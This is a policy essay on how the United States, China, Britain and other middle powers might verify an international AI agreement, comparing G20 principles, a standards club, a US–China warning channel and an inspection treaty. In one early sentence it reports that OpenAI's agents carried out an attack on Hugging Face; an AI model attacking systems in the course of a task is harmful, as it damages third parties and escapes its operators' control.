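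Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has made the fullest case for putting the AI race first. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he argued that attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If he is right, inspections that delayed American models would weaken the defence against people who ignore the agreement. He overstated his case, since OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But inspectors in data centres could do little about attackers who had already downloaded a capable model.

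The leading country also has more secrets for inspectors to learn, so even an honest exchange of inspections could help China more than the United States. But Bessent defended the incident channel by saying that the two leading AI powers should move from opacity to more transparency (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). He evidently thinks some openness serves American interests.

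The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, but with conditions. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. It also barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis and required them to have a warrant if a plant's owner refused them entry. Similar conditions in an AI treaty could keep inspectors out of the sites that matter most. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could insist on such conditions by threatening to vote against it.

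### Beijing

Xi has spoken much more favourably about AI rules than Trump has. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that some people in Washington see the organisation as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains.

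China's main complaint is that the United States asks for cooperation while restricting Chinese technology. When Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Export controls are the United States' strongest source of leverage. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington excluded them from the September talks on an incident channel. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) reports that, after Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips.

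A count of China's chips would be particularly sensitive because it could show American officials how many had been smuggled in and help them close those smuggling routes. A Chinese leader who sincerely wanted human control of AI might still refuse the count unless the United States offered something in return.

The two governments also describe their agreement differently. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported a broader statement by Xi that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither account includes a way to verify compliance.

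Xiao writes that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, so scholars' proposals are the best guide to what China might accept. Xiao suggests emergency contact points, a joint technical working group, and common approaches to testing and incident reporting. None of these would require letting foreigners into Chinese laboratories. Xiao also asks both sides not to impose new sanctions just before a meeting. Washington took a similar step when it tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit.

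In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western scholars, discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and call for research that both countries can trust. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but Chinese scholars are at least free to publish with foreigners on how to check an agreement.

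China already admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants, so it doesn't reject foreign inspection on principle. It might accept an international team with Chinese members more readily than a team of Americans.

### The middle powers

Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The phrase "coalition of the willing" suggests a different role, in which countries that agree on rules adopt them first and invite others to join later. The phrase comes from the group of countries supporting Ukraine, which have worked for almost two years on a post-war security arrangement that does not yet exist. One person involved told Politico that success would be a huge victory for the middle powers, Enikos reported.

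Other governments want verification. The Tribune reports that in September, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya were among the signatories, but the leaders of the United States and China were not.

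Most of these governments would be asking for inspections of other countries' companies, so they would give up little themselves. A signature from the United Arab Emirates is a bigger commitment, because the country hosts large AI data centres that inspectors might want to visit.

American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford figures cited by Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. The middle powers therefore need leverage other than their own models. As customers, they can demand audits. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory chips, and the Netherlands could do the same with chipmaking machines. Countries that host data centres can make inspection a condition of building one.

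Suppliers probably have the most power, but they have a lot to lose. South Korea relies on American military protection, so it is unlikely to withhold memory chips from American companies over an audit. Buyers can make threats with less risk. According to The Tribune's article, competition between Washington and Beijing for markets gives countries such as India leverage.

India would probably also object to an AI agreement as discriminatory if it let the leading powers exempt their own military data centres from inspection. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. In a deal with the United States completed in 2008, India put civilian reactors under international safeguards but kept its military sites outside them.

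France has a leading AI company, Mistral, so it has more to lose from strict rules than most middle powers. In 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for the makers of general-purpose models, preferring codes of conduct. But according to Enikos, Emmanuel Macron was among the people who later convinced Burnham that AI mattered. French support for audits would be more credible if Mistral were audited first.

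Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Britain has to persuade them while keeping the coalition together, but it doesn't yet seem to have told either country what it wants. One Labour MP complained to Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain was asking of the G20. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a great deal of work.

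### What do the companies want?

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo, which builds such tools. A company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals has good reason to want verification, which would show whether they had slowed down too. An established company may also like rules that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford to follow.

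IBTimes UK reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI laws in a November essay, including risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development. OpenAI's Sam Altman went further in May 2023, when he and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits. But in 2025 he told American senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, has suggested an international research centre for advanced AI and a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects.

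Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He thought safe development should happen in the open. Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips, but Huang's argument has some merit, since outsiders can study a published model much more thoroughly than one they can use only through a company's filters.

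Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that open models would be safer because outsiders could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as models approached superintelligence. Once a model is public, inspectors can examine it freely but can no longer control who runs it. An agreement would therefore have to include inspections before release, when companies are most worried about secrecy.

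### Too early, too weak, or the wrong goal?

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) prefers a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on its own safeguards without first reaching a joint agreement. This avoids the problem of secrecy and can begin now, but it gives neither country much protection if the other's safeguards are poor.

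Chatham House (2026) is more pessimistic in an earlier report on the deadlock in AI governance, concluding that coordination is close to impossible under present conditions because the United States and China put national advantage first and the middle powers are falling further behind in AI. It advises governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use it to reach an agreement. A crisis might make leaders accept inspectors they had previously refused, but it could also make them more secretive. After discovering what new models could do to computer networks, the US government asked companies to withhold the models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

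Some people want much more than inspection. In October 2025, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe AI applications. They think an agreement that allows development to continue would leave the main danger in place. Opponents of a ban think it would give up large benefits to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and would reward whoever cheated.

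Voters may be more open to restrictions than their leaders are. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. People who think AI is developing too fast could still object to Chinese inspectors in the United States.

### Four forms of agreement

A G20 text that repeats Burnham's principles would be the least demanding agreement, and a treaty with inspectors would be the most demanding. Two other options would fall between them: a club of countries with shared standards, and a warning arrangement between the United States and China.

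| Form | Who must join | Inspection it needs | Who could run the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 text of principles | Ideally all members; it loses much of its value without the United States and China | None to adopt it; reviews of members' laws to show whether they act on it | A group of national AI institutes |
| Standards club with market access | Enough large markets to make staying out expensive | Audits of developers that want to sell to members | AISI and partner institutes, with approved private auditors |
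| US–China warning arrangement | The United States and China | Little for incident alerts; monitoring of large data centres if it covers training runs | Contact points and a technical group; reciprocal teams for training runs |
| Treaty with inspectors | The United States, China, the main chipmaking countries and any likely host of a secret site | Access to declared data centres, chip records and suspected sites | A new agency, reciprocal teams or both |

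A G20 text is the easiest agreement to reach because each government can accept it without admitting inspectors. If members also agreed to review each other's AI laws, they would learn which governments had acted, but not whether a developer had told its own government the truth.

A standards club could start without the United States or China. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual sales, a quarter of them in club countries. Staying out would cost it $10 billion a year. If an audit delayed its new products by a month, it would lose at most about $3.3 billion in sales, so it should admit the auditors. But if it also believed the delay would reduce its chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by two percentage points, it would expect to lose another $20 billion and would leave the club. A club therefore works better on companies that care mainly about current sales than on those that expect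 superintelligence to make those sales unimportant.

The club might also divide countries into competing regimes. Chan and Alden, researchers at the London School of Economics, warn that regimes led by the G7 and China could split standards and disrupt AI supply chains. Britain could reduce this risk by letting Chinese developers qualify for the club on the same terms as American ones, although some members would object on security grounds.

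The United States and China have made the most progress on the warning arrangement. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing models before release, in addition to the incident channel they had already agreed on, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). War on the Rocks points out that the channel has no enforcement or verification and is better understood as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings between rivals.

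Governments can also fail to use a channel. The Tribune's article argues that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was, whereas nobody has agreed which AI incidents require a call. Even in a clear case, the other side may refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

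Alerts before large training runs would be more useful, but harder to check. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each could detect the other's launches with its own satellites and radar, so it would have known if the other had launched without notice. Satellites can't detect the start of a training run, so checking these alerts would require at least some of the data centre monitoring that a treaty needs.

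### Who would run the inspections?

AISI is the obvious choice of inspector for a standards club. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for the American testing agency, though the Associated Press gives a lower figure for the American agency. But AISI is part of the British government, which has announced an AI defence partnership with the United States, so China would hardly regard it as neutral. A club could reduce this problem by sending mixed teams from several institutes and letting the developer reject a limited number of inspectors.

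A new agency would look more neutral but take years to set up. Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began in 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its inspectorate began work in 1997. If G20 leaders agreed in Manchester to create an AI agency and setting it up also took four years, the first inspectors would arrive in late 2031.

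Rivals can set up inspections faster by inspecting each other. Argentina and Brazil, both G20 members, had secret nuclear programmes and little reason to trust each other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so other governments don't have to rely on the two countries' own findings. The United States and China could similarly inspect each other's AI sites while a small international staff checked their findings. However, Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian government and begun cooperating on nuclear matters in the 1980s, and neither thought it was about to win a race for a decisive weapon.

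If the United States and China inspected each other without outside inspectors, middle powers would also have to rely on what the two chose to tell them. A third country might reasonably fear that each would overlook the other's lapses to protect the deal, but it might still prefer this arrangement to no inspection.

Each government also needs a domestic body that can deal with the inspectors. According to Lee and Hedlin, American federal law doesn't specifically require AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, so the US government might have nothing to pass on to inspectors. China has broad power over its companies but spreads AI oversight across several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* explains that some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many experts work in institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models.

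*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American research institute IAPS, proposes bringing technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists into the talks. They would join subgroups supervised by a coordinating group, with reviews after incidents. The format is borrowed from an existing US–China agreement on military safety at sea. IAPS proposes introducing the arrangement in phases, which would let both sides practise on minor cases before an emergency.

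### What are governments doing to prepare?

Britain has done the most visible diplomatic preparation. Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to Delo, China's government has sent officials from its internet regulator and main economic planning agency to AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is designing incident reporting but has no regulatory power. Bills in Congress that would create a federal reporting duty have stalled.

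Public money has gone mainly to testing models and making them safer. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control. This research could help inspectors decide what to look for, but it would not help them detect a secret training run in a foreign data centre. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, mainly to catch smuggling.

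Early demonstrations of verification equipment need not cost much. If ten engineers each cost $300,000 a year, six months of their work would cost $1.5 million, which is a tenth of the American testing agency's budget and less than 2% of AISI's. A system for every large data centre would cost far more, but governments could learn a lot from these demonstrations before deciding whether to buy one.

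Governments have paid for research on verification before. In the 1960s the United States funded more than 100 seismic stations around the world, partly to learn how to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. The treaty banning such tests came decades later, and in the meantime scientists used the data to study earthquakes. AI monitoring could also have other uses, such as protecting models from theft or letting a customer check which model a cloud company is running.

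Developers could help without public money by publishing more about how computing, data and model design relate to capabilities, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends. Treaty negotiators need this information to set a sensible compute threshold. The article argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of it already, so sharing it would hardly change the balance between them. That argument is less convincing for a new algorithm that only one company has.

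### What would show that a position had moved?

Changes in law, budgets and access are better evidence than speeches, and some of the most useful signs would be small:

- The United States passes a federal incident-reporting law, or lets AISI test a new model without waiting for an American review to finish.
- China names one agency to handle AI incidents and lets foreign experts test monitoring equipment at a Chinese data centre.
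- Washington and Beijing publish the same definition of an incident that requires an alert.
- India or France offers to have its own developers audited on the terms it wants for others.
- A developer signs a contract that lets outside evaluators publish their findings without its permission.

Britain could provide one such sign on its own by inviting a team from several countries to inspect a British data centre. The inspection would reveal little about American or Chinese models, but other governments could see what inspectors ask for and which secrets leak.

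The first evidence of whether governments will accept inspection should come well before the Manchester summit. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate at the G20 for British prime ministers, told Politico that officials usually shape a summit's agreement at their first meetings in December or January and again in March. If the drafts still don't specify who gets access to what by the spring of 2027, Britain will probably have to seek inspection arrangements outside the G20 text.
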